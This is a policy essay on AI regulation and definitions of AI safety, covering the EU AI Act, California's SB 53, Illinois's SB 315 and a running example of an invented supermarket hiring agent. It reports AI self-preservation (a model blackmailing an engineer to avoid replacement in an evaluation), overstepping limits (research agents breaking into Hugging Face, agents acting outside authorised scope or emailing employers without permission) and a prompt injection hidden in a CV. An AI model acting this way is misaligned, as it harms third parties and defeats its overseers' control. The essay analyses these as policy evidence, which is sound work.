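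The same month, the journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about jobs but that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that a measure is extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies and users who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, they argued, the stronger its justification has to be. They placed voluntary testing before release low on this scale and called export controls on chips modest, so they don't oppose every precaution.

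Both essays appeared before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, *At a glance*, runs to August 2026, and none of its titles refers to the break-in. But the event bears on their argument, because their original essay said that AI's risks come mainly from its use and much less from its development. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible, and the harm occurred during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expected tests to expose bad behaviour before anyone trusted a system, and this one did, but the model harmed another company in the process.

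What happened next supports their preference for resilience. Hugging Face couldn't use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. This precaution against attackers left Hugging Face with fewer defences, one of the drawbacks of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about. One case doesn't show that such limits do more harm than good, since nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

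Outsiders also had trouble finding out what had gone wrong. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, as saying that OpenAI should share far more so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI published its account about a month later. A reporting law of the kind that both sides support would have required OpenAI to share this information without being asked.

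## Do laws on AI need the concept of alignment?

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it may not have covered the break-in. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and there is no sign that the agents caused any of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' actions fit this description.

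METR called the episode a misalignment incident, which is easier to understand. A regulator might therefore want the word "misalignment" in the law, but it may work badly there even if it works well in an incident report, because a company can lose money over what a word in a statute means.

### What a legal duty needs

A legal duty needs someone who must carry it out, a trigger that people can observe, evidence that an outsider can check, and a remedy for breaches. With a speed limit, the duty falls on drivers, the trigger is driving above the posted speed, the evidence comes from a camera, and the remedy is a fine.

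If a law required only that developers ensure their AI models are aligned, it would be clear who has the duty, at least until someone else downloads a model and retrains it. But a court would also need to know whose intentions or values count in a case like the café owner's fake reviews, and the law would not specify that.

Deciding what would trigger the law is a bigger problem. As Krueger points out, no system has ever been perfectly aligned, so every developer would break the law as soon as it took effect unless it set a minimum level of alignment. On Christiano's definition, applying that minimum would require measuring what a system is trying to do. Developers could offer test results as evidence, but deceptive alignment would make those results unreliable.

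As a remedy, a court could order a developer to compensate victims or withdraw a model, but an order to align the model would not be useful, because researchers on both sides of the debate agree that alignment is unsolved.

Vagueness alone is no reason to keep the concept of alignment out of the law. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and courts have worked out what that means case by case. But a court can compare a driver with other drivers, and there isn't yet a settled professional practice of aligning models to compare a developer with.

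The table shows how seven sets of rules deal with the same needs. Remedies are mostly fines and orders to withdraw a system, so the last column gives the role of alignment instead.

| Rules | Trigger | Who has the duty | Evidence an outsider can check | Role of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on manipulation, social scoring and similar practices | Selling a system for a banned practice, or using one | Providers and professional users | What the system does and whom it harms | None |
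| EU ban on AI-generated intimate images, from 2 December 2026 | A system meant for such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards | Providers, and professional users who make the images | Whether the system produces the images, and records of its safeguards | Training a model to refuse is one possible safeguard |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A listed use, such as screening job applicants | Providers and the organisations that use the system | Documents on risks, data, accuracy and human oversight | None, though the provider's intended purpose matters |
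| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Capabilities that create a "systemic risk" | The model's provider | Model evaluations and records of adversarial testing | One source of risk among several |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans and confidential incident reports | Not mentioned, but "evading the control" of the developer or user is |
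| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | The same | The same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The same |
| China's rules on human-like AI services, as drafted in December 2025 | A service that imitates a human personality | The provider | How the service treats a user who is in distress or can't stop using it | None needed |

### Practices, uses and models in the EU

Under Article 1, the purposes of the EU AI Act include protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment from the harmful effects of AI. The Act defines this aim in terms of what people could lose, so a system can follow everyone's instructions and still fall short of it.

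The Act's bans come closest to ignoring intentions. In EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online edition of the amended text, the ban on manipulation covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The words "or the effect" mean that a company can't escape the ban by showing that it had a different objective.

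However, the techniques must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", so purpose still matters. If a chatbot learned to flatter people because flattery earned it good ratings, it is hard to say whose purpose that was. The ban on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty avoids this difficulty because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". A regulator would probably find that ban easier to use against a chatbot that exploits lonely pensioners.

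For high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, the Act requires providers to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Much of this resembles Khlaaf's hazard analysis. The provider's intentions matter mainly through the system's "intended purpose", the use described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The intended purpose works like Khlaaf's operating domain.

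The EU amended these rules in July 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus", European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One change lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias. The regulation gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, which can keep whole groups of people from a service. A city testing a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check for bias might rely on this permission, and wouldn't need a theory of the model's aims to do so.

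But the duties for high-risk uses don't apply yet. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, the Omnibus postponed them nine days before the first were due. The new dates are in December 2027 and August 2028. The later one is for systems covered by existing EU product legislation, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The main reasons given in the regulation are that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready, though people who suspect that fear of superintelligence pushes discrimination aside might see the delay as evidence.

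The EU AI Act mentions alignment in *Recital 110*, which covers the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models. It lists risks to which international work on AI has drawn attention, including intentional misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure and models that make copies of themselves. An earlier sentence mentions discriminatory content. The recital doesn't specify whose intent a model should be aligned with.

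The mention of alignment is in a recital, which explains the reasons for a law and helps courts interpret it but doesn't create a duty. The law's duties are more practical. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* describes them as evaluating the model, documenting adversarial testing (in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave) and keeping it secure.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, goes further. Its chapter on safety and security makes loss of control one of four risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess, and lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause. A developer that signed the code but never looked at alignment would therefore have trouble showing that it had complied. Developers have to look for misalignment and reduce the risk, but they don't break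 the law merely because a model is misaligned.

The European Commission says that AI agents aren't a separate legal category and that the existing rules on AI systems and models apply to them. That avoids arguments about what counts as an agent, but it also means there are no rules specifically for agents.

### Rules against a single harm

The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images shows that a law can target a harm by naming it. The ban wasn't in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU's member governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and that the European Parliament proposed a similar ban. It will take effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator.

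The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. (A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.) A provider may not sell a system intended for making such material. A provider of a general image generator breaks the ban only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and it hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them; the technical ability to produce nudity is not an offence alone.

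"Reproducible" is a useful word for an inspector, who can test it by trying to generate the image. "Reasonable and adequate" is vaguer, but the regulation gives examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and "refusal training". Refusal training is an alignment technique, where alignment means matching the developer's wishes. Alignment is therefore one of several ways to meet a requirement that the law states without using that concept. A provider that prevented the images with filters alone could comply even if its model did not refuse to generate them.

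Before the EU adopted the ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable when someone else gets around them. It raised particular concern for open-source developers, who can't control what people do with the models they download. The final text addresses much of this concern by basing the standard for safeguards on what is reasonable for the particular system, including how the provider releases it. But providers must also respond when people report that the safeguards have failed.

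The ban has a gap, because the Act's definition of a professional user, or "deployer", leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore does not apply to a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate, and any case against him would have to rest on other law, such as criminal law. The ban targets the companies that make the tool available to him, and it carries the Act's highest level of fine.

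China has also regulated one kind of service, human-like AI, with rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom agents that imitate people. The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. An inspector could check both duties in an afternoon, without knowing whether the chatbot has a goal of keeping the user in the conversation.

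An obvious weakness of rules like these is that someone has to know about the harm before writing them. The EU banned tools for making fake nudes only after they had spread widely. No legislature in 2020 could have written a rule against agents that attack another company to find out how a test is scored.

### What California and Illinois ask of developers

SB 53 tries to deal with harms that haven't happened. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

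- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The word "alignment" doesn't appear in the law, and the verb "align" appears only twice, once about incentives and once about legal definitions. The legislature described conduct instead. The law treats a model as dangerous if it helps a terrorist build a weapon or if it escapes its developer's control. The first model may be perfectly aligned with the terrorist's intentions, while the second is probably aligned with nobody's.

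Rules that describe a model's conduct still refer partly to its intentions. "Evading" suggests something more than a malfunction, and the reporting rule on deception concerns a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, so a developer could argue that its model had only made a mistake. The phrase "developer or user" also leaves open what happens when the two want different things, as when a user persuades a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. The high threshold for harm makes such arguments less likely to matter.

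That threshold also excludes most of the harms people face now. If 60 people killed themselves over a year after a chatbot encouraged them to, their deaths would not be a single incident, and the chatbot would not clearly have done any of the three things. A hiring program that wrongly rejected a million applicants wouldn't meet the threshold either. This isn't necessarily a fault in SB 53, because a state can address other harms in other laws. Two weeks after SB 53, California adopted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. But people may mistake SB 53 for the state's complete policy on AI safety.

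The law mainly relies on safety plans, called frontier AI frameworks, which developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish. They must explain how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and respond to incidents. They must also cover risks from using models inside the company, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This requirement is relevant to the Hugging Face break-in because an internal research model was mainly responsible. A developer that breaks its own plan, or makes false statements about it, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue even for a company that only just reaches the threshold.

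A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments that narrowed the bill. They merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Near misses are often the best warning of a disaster, so the narrower reporting requirement may deprive the state of some of the information it most needs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that California would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. Illinois has tried to fix this with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent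 audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* contrasts it with the laws of California and New York, which only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines the company, so the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* is slightly misleading. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety plans and disclosure, describe any important departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the plan. The Act does not require the auditor to determine whether a model is aligned or safe.

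Suppose a company promises in its plan to withhold any agent that acts outside its authorised scope in more than 5% of test runs. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, recorded a result of 3% and followed its own procedure. Alignment with the developer's instructions then matters legally, because the company has promised to test for it. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether 5% is a sensible limit, and another company could make no such promise and still pass its audit.

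The audit is still worth having. The auditor may see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and the public will see only a redacted report. The law also requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it uses California's definition of such an incident, so another company in OpenAI's position could make the same arguments.

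### From "Safety" to "Security"

Legislatures avoided the word "alignment", and in 2025 two governments also removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also deals mainly with national security.

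Work on bias declined in both countries. In Britain, the data protection and equality regulators still have powers over discriminatory software, so they can deal with the problem if they have the staff. In the United States, the meaning of "bias" changed. Wired reported in March 2025 that the government had told the American institute's research partners to stop mentioning "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Someone who searched official documents for "bias" might conclude that the government still cared about problems such as lenders turning down black applicants, when it meant something quite different by the word.

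Fear of superintelligence did not cause all of these changes. The American ones had more to do with the Trump administration's dislike of anything it considered "woke", and the same officials were dismissive of talk about extinction. Britain's announcement is better evidence for critics of alignment, because it gave the seriousness of the risks it kept as the reason for the narrower focus. In July 2025, within six months of dropping its focus on bias, the renamed British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that began with £15 million, though nobody has shown that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias.

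### Why a regulator might want alignment tests

The laws in California and Illinois rely heavily on capabilities, meaning what a model is able to do. For an AI agent, how it uses those capabilities matters too. If two agents are equally good at hacking but only one stays on the computers it has permission to use, a regulator would want to treat them differently. Waiting for an incident to reveal the difference could allow serious harm. The best evidence available beforehand comes from testing how each agent behaves, which is roughly what developers mean by an alignment evaluation.

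The law can use such evidence without deciding what a machine wants. Under the old common law, a dog's owner was liable for a bite if he knew that the dog was inclined to bite people. Courts looked at the dog's past behavior rather than its motives. A regulator could likewise treat a model's record of exceeding instructions as evidence of a dangerous tendency, whatever its cause inside the model.

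Developers already publish results of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included an alignment assessment. In one invented scenario, the model worked for a company, learned that a new system would replace it and found emails showing that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Even when the emails said the new system shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how often customers would meet such behaviour, but an outsider could try to reproduce the result.

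In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had since gone further and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is close to the evidence a law on agents would need. The behaviour is observable, it concerns whether the model follows its developer's instructions, and the clear remedy is to keep the model off the market.

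Anthropic released its model after a troubling result, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions may have been right, because the blackmail scenario was contrived and Astra came after several real break-ins. But each company decided for itself. Releasing Astra would probably not have violated SB 53 unless OpenAI's published plan had ruled it out or OpenAI had misled the public about the risk.

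### Developers who grade themselves

Such evidence is weak because the company with the most to gain from a good result usually designs the test, runs it and decides what counts as passing. A developer can choose an easy scenario, or train a model until it does well on that scenario without improving elsewhere. Even an honest developer has reason to prefer tests that its models can pass by the release date.

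In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI had committed itself to in the April 2025 version of the framework, its policy on severe risks. They sorted the policy's provisions by how binding each one is, from allowing an action to requiring it. They also compared the policy with the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository, which Saeri had helped to build.

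Coggins and colleagues found that the policy requested, but did not require, evaluations in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself). It gave no priority to evaluating 21 of the repository's 24 categories. These included discrimination and AI that pursues its own goals, though for the latter the policy called for some research but no systematic evaluation. So in early 2025, OpenAI's main policy on severe risk did not require models to pass a test of alignment. They note that the company did evaluate its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, deception and scheming outside this policy.

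They were also concerned about who makes the final decision. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision, though the policy doesn't specify when it must. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protection. It has to announce this publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. It also has to judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

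Some of the criticism is overstated. Coggins and colleagues say that the policy "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a "medium" ability to enable severe harm, because OpenAI dropped that category, saying it hadn't affected the company's work. But declining to add safeguards isn't the same as encouraging release. They also cite a May 2024 announcement to say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board committee that oversees his decisions. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee would become independent, with a different chair and without Altman. The paper examines one version of one company's policy, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show what other developers promise or what OpenAI does in practice.

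They complain that the policy is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". In California, a large developer that breaks its published plan can now face a penalty. But if the plan allows the chief executive to overrule the safety group, he doesn't break it by doing so, and the threat of a penalty gives the company's lawyers a reason to write more such exceptions. An Illinois auditor could at least report that senior safety staff had no real power.

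Legislators who want alignment evidence to count would have to take some of these choices away from developers. The law could name a behaviour, such as an agent entering computers it has no permission to use, and set the test result above which the developer may not release the agent. A public institute or independent laboratory could design the test and keep the scenarios secret until the agent takes it. Officials would have to revise the test often, and an agent could still pass it and misbehave later. But the law could specify who has the duty, when it applies, what evidence is required and what the remedy is, all without using the word "alignment".

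## What should a definition of AI safety for policy cover?

A law that bans one behaviour, such as an AI agent entering computers without permission, can work without a definition of AI safety. But a government that sets up an AI safety institute needs one to decide which harms the staff will look for and which they will leave to other departments. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which differ on both ordinary harms and extinction.

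An invented case makes the disagreements easier to see. A supermarket chain uses an AI agent to screen people who apply for jobs, and the agent has four effects:

- *Ranking.* It ranks older applicants lower because the chain hired few of them in the past, though nobody asked it to.
- *Leak.* An outsider sends in a CV that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and emails him other applicants' files.
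- *Contact.* It writes to applicants' current employers to check their work history, which it has no permission to do. Some bosses learn that their staff are looking for other jobs.
- *Replacement.* It works well enough that the chain dismisses 30 of its 40 recruiters.

### Whose harm counts?

The broadest short definition comes from a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners that Columbia University and Mozilla held in San Francisco in November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) defines safety as "the absence of harm to people or the environment resulting from a system's outcomes". This is close to the definition that Khlaaf, a co-author, took from engineering. It doesn't mention anyone's intentions, and it covers applicants who never chose to deal with the agent. François and colleagues complain that discussions of AI safety concentrate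 on a system's users and neglect other people affected by its decisions.

They use cars to show how many choices remain. A safety standard may protect only the driver, or it may also protect small children, disabled passengers and pedestrians. A large car may appeal to its buyer but be more dangerous for everyone outside it. People can also disagree about whether air pollution is a car safety issue. In the supermarket case, the applicants are like the pedestrians. The dismissed recruiters are more like people who breathe exhaust fumes, since they are clearly worse off but not everyone would call this a safety problem.

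Alignment research includes a technical argument for counting outsiders. Stanford HAI's report on the November 2023 workshop describes a mathematical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Under mild assumptions, a machine that optimises only some of the things its owner cares about eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for the owner. This resembles Russell's point about variables missing from a machine's formula.

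At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a group of people who each care about something different. If the machine ignores what one of them cares about, that person misses out on the benefits and also ends up worse off. For example, the chain might score its agent on how quickly it fills vacancies and how long new staff stay. Applicants' privacy isn't part of the score, so writing to their employers can raise the score, and the loss of privacy doesn't lower it. The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent, and participants questioned how well it applies to real systems. For instance, if people stopped applying to a chain that exposed them, the score would fall too.

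The harms people face also depend on where they live. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) treats AI safety as a social and technical subject that covers threats to "the security of both humanity and the environment". It points out that a diagnostic program is unreliable if the clinic loses power while using it, however good the model is. It also cites a 2018 study of facial recognition by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women.

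Segun and colleagues also count dependence on American and Chinese technology companies as a risk, so the victim could be a whole country. This stretches the word "safety", because renting computers from a foreign company can be unwise without being unsafe. Dependence is more clearly a safety matter if, for example, a political dispute cuts off a hospital's software.

### Which causes count?

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would limit safety to accidents. They define safety as an AI system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", and security as the system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

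They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the line is noisy, Alice can add a checksum, a number computed from the message. Bob repeats the calculation to check whether noise has changed anything. A checksum doesn't stop an enemy who changes the message on purpose, because the enemy can compute a new checksum to match. To guard against that, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob have. The protection she needs therefore depends on whether the threat is noise or an enemy, even though the damage to the message may be the same.

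By these definitions, the supermarket agent's ranking and contact are safety failures, and the leak is a security failure. Lin and colleagues stress that the two are connected. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car can cause a crash, and a system that accepts inputs too readily is easier to attack. An agent that follows instructions in a CV could have this weakness. Replacing recruiters is neither kind of failure, because nobody attacked the agent and the chain intended to save money on recruiters.

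Under this division, if the chain had told the agent to rank older applicants lower, the harm would no longer be a safety matter, because it was intended, but it would not be an attack on the system either. Lin and colleagues sometimes include deliberate misuse under security. However, the protections they list there, such as encryption and access control, are meant to keep attackers out and do nothing about an owner who discriminates. Their distinction is useful for choosing between engineering methods, but an institute that used it to decide whom to help could turn applicants away because the harm to them was intended.

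François and colleagues also separate safety from security, but less strictly. The risks they cover include leaked personal information and simple tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, which are so common that developers have to expect them. They leave attacks by highly skilled people for a separate discussion.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh propose a "pluralistic" conception of AI safety, with room for everyone who already works on it, including people who fear extinction. They think that defining the field by extinction may exclude researchers who approach safety differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. These are good reasons for a research field to be open, but a ministry has to decide whom to fund. It is also unclear what their conception covers. The kinds of risk in their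 review of 383 papers include attacks and agents whose goals conflict with people's preferences, but none is about jobs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also leave open what "sociotechnical AI safety" means.

Governments have also backed a narrower scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced abilities of general-purpose AI. It drops bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, but keeps fraud, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy. Its scope therefore excludes some present harms but still includes some social ones.

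Bengio and colleagues justify the change by saying that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, can cover the broader concerns. Several people from the dispute over alignment worked on the report, including Russell, Nelson, Narayanan, Kapoor and Kasirzadeh, though it doesn't necessarily represent their views. The reasons for the change make sense for a scientific report that recommends no policies. But a government would be wrong to use the same scope in its definition of safety, because a harm that is already well understood may need less research but more enforcement.

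### A model, a system in use or a society?

Some definitions still put alignment at the centre. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells network and security products, describes safety as keeping AI systems' behaviour "aligned with human values and ethics". *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines safety as both preventing harm and making systems "function as intended". Under both definitions, the agent's letters to employers would be a safety failure, because neither the chain nor the applicants wanted them. The phrase "human values" gives little guidance on the ranking until somebody decides whose values count.

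François and colleagues focus on the system in use. Like Khlaaf, they argue that nobody can assure a system's safety without considering what it is for. They also explain why developers tend to prefer smaller measures, such as filters on a model's output, which a company can often add without changing how it builds the model. In the supermarket case, a filter that blocked emails to unapproved addresses would prevent the leak and the unauthorised contact but would not help the older applicants.

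*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, takes the sociotechnical approach that Lazar and Nelson recommend and looks beyond the AI system itself. It covers concerns from unfair software to superintelligence. One of its proposals is to study AI accidents in their social setting. An investigator of the supermarket leak would then ask why the agent could open every applicant's file and whether anyone checked its emails, as well as why the model followed the instructions in the CV.

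A definition of AI safety that covers all of society may exclude very little. At the Stanford workshop, the computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen pointed out that problems people describe as misalignment also occur on services such as WhatsApp, where AI plays little or no part. An AI safety institute that took responsibility for all these problems would soon be regulating messaging services as well.

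Another speaker, Shalaleh Rismani, described a way to set the boundary case by case. In System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, analysts first list the losses people want to avoid. They then map who or what controls each part of the process, identify which control actions would be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. For the supermarket, the analysts might list "an applicant's employer learns of the application" as a loss. They would find that the agent can send emails without approval, and might recommend that a person approve any message to an outsider. The analysis would cover the model, the email system and the chain's staff, because each affects whether the loss occurs.

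The method requires people to know beforehand which losses they care about and to have some control over the system. These conditions are harder to meet for a chatbot that can discuss almost anything. Rismani also thought security methods were usually better suited to deliberate harm. The method can't be used to determine whether the recruiters' jobs belong on the list of losses.

### How the definitions treat the supermarket's agent

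The table shows which of the four effects would count as AI safety issues under each proposal. The entries are judgements, since none of the proposals discusses this case.

| Proposal | Ranking | Leak | Contact | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | No, it is a security matter | Yes | No |
| François and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes by the definition, but they left effects on work out of their study |
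| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Segun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curtis and colleagues | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably, though none of their 15 proposals is mainly about jobs |
| Bengio and colleagues | No, bias is now outside the scope | Partly, since they cover cyberattacks but no longer privacy as a subject | Yes | Yes |

Unauthorised contact is the only effect that every proposal clearly covers. It is also the clearest failure of alignment, which may help explain why people so easily treat alignment as the whole of safety. The proposals disagree most about the lost jobs. Lin and colleagues cover the ranking but not the replacement, while Bengio and colleagues cover only the replacement. Two governments that followed different proposals could therefore both promise to make AI safe and neglect different people.

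Two entries need qualifying. Segun and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether safety covers the leak. In a footnote, they limit safety to unintended harm and treat security as a separate subject, but in the main text they include security risks and begin their survey with malicious use. Bengio and colleagues' report is about general-purpose AI, so it would cover none of the effects if the chain used a program built only to rank applicants.

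### Objections to a broad definition

A broad definition may make priorities unclear. Lin and colleagues warn that using "safety" and "security" loosely can dilute research and lead to policies that don't fit the problem. An institute responsible for addressing discrimination, hacking, disobedient agents and unemployment might divide its effort too much to do enough about any of them.

But a definition only has to say what belongs on the list, and officials can still rank the items. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is a useful model because it rates the evidence for each risk separately from its severity. It puts employment in a category of social and structural risks whose long-term effects are still emerging but could be severe. An official with both ratings might pay for better data on lost jobs and order immediate action on leaks. This only partly answers the objection,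 because a minister can also use a long list to hide which items receive no money. Publishing a budget for each kind of harm would make this harder to hide.

Another worry is that companies could call any improvement "safety". If safety means agreement with human values, the supermarket's supplier could make the agent more polite and advertise the change as a safety measure. Participants at the Stanford workshop had a related concern about companies that evaluate their own models.

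A narrow definition doesn't prevent this, because if safety means functioning as intended, a supplier can describe every corrected error as a safety improvement. A better protection is to require the supplier to name the harm, who it affects and how much it claims to have reduced it, and to have an outsider check the result in use. For example, the supplier might claim that the agent now ranks equally qualified applicants of different ages about equally. The outsider could check this against the supermarket's applications, and would not count the agent's politeness as evidence.

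The most difficult objection is that social harms are hard to turn into technical requirements. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that goals such as fairness are difficult to formalise in a way that applies everywhere. Participants at Stanford worried that researchers sometimes choose a formula before they understand the harm. Their example was intersectionality, or harm specific to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as migrant women in Amsterdam. A bias test on the supermarket's agent would detect such harm only for the combinations of groups that somebody had thought to include.

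Public participation can help with some of this. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic told the workshop about a project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a language model and could propose their own. The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a standard test, though the differences were fairly small. Curtis and colleagues point out that such methods can't settle who should have a say, how to measure their preferences or how to combine them. They also warn against "democracy washing", in which a company consults the public but keeps all the power.

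Many useful requirements don't have to be technical. Curtis and colleagues suggest clearer rules on who is liable for harm, records that help establish what caused it, and feedback from a wide range of people before a powerful system goes into use. The supermarket's applicants could benefit from all of these without anyone finding a perfect formula for fairness, though the recruiters would probably benefit less. Curtis and colleagues left out proposals to create public institutions or change how companies are organised, because these didn't involve new research. Such changes might do more for people about to lose their jobs than any of the research.

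### An objection to "safe AI" itself

In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech that defined AI safety broadly, to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Many critics of the focus on extinction welcomed this. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, argued in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that even this broad definition could limit what governments do, because a policy built around "safe AI" leads to audits, standards and reporting requirements. Such a policy may not address the constant surveillance and weakened position of workers that, in his view, make AI profitable.

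Chen draws a comparison with American policing. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa describes how the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". In her account, this helped make lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers then focused on modernising the police and making procedures fair, and found it harder to challenge the system of punishment itself.

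Something similar could happen at the supermarket chain. After an audit, the agent ranks older applicants fairly, ignores hidden instructions and writes to nobody without permission. The chain can now call the agent safe, even though the 30 recruiters are still out of work and the chain may still keep every applicant's file to train its next agent.

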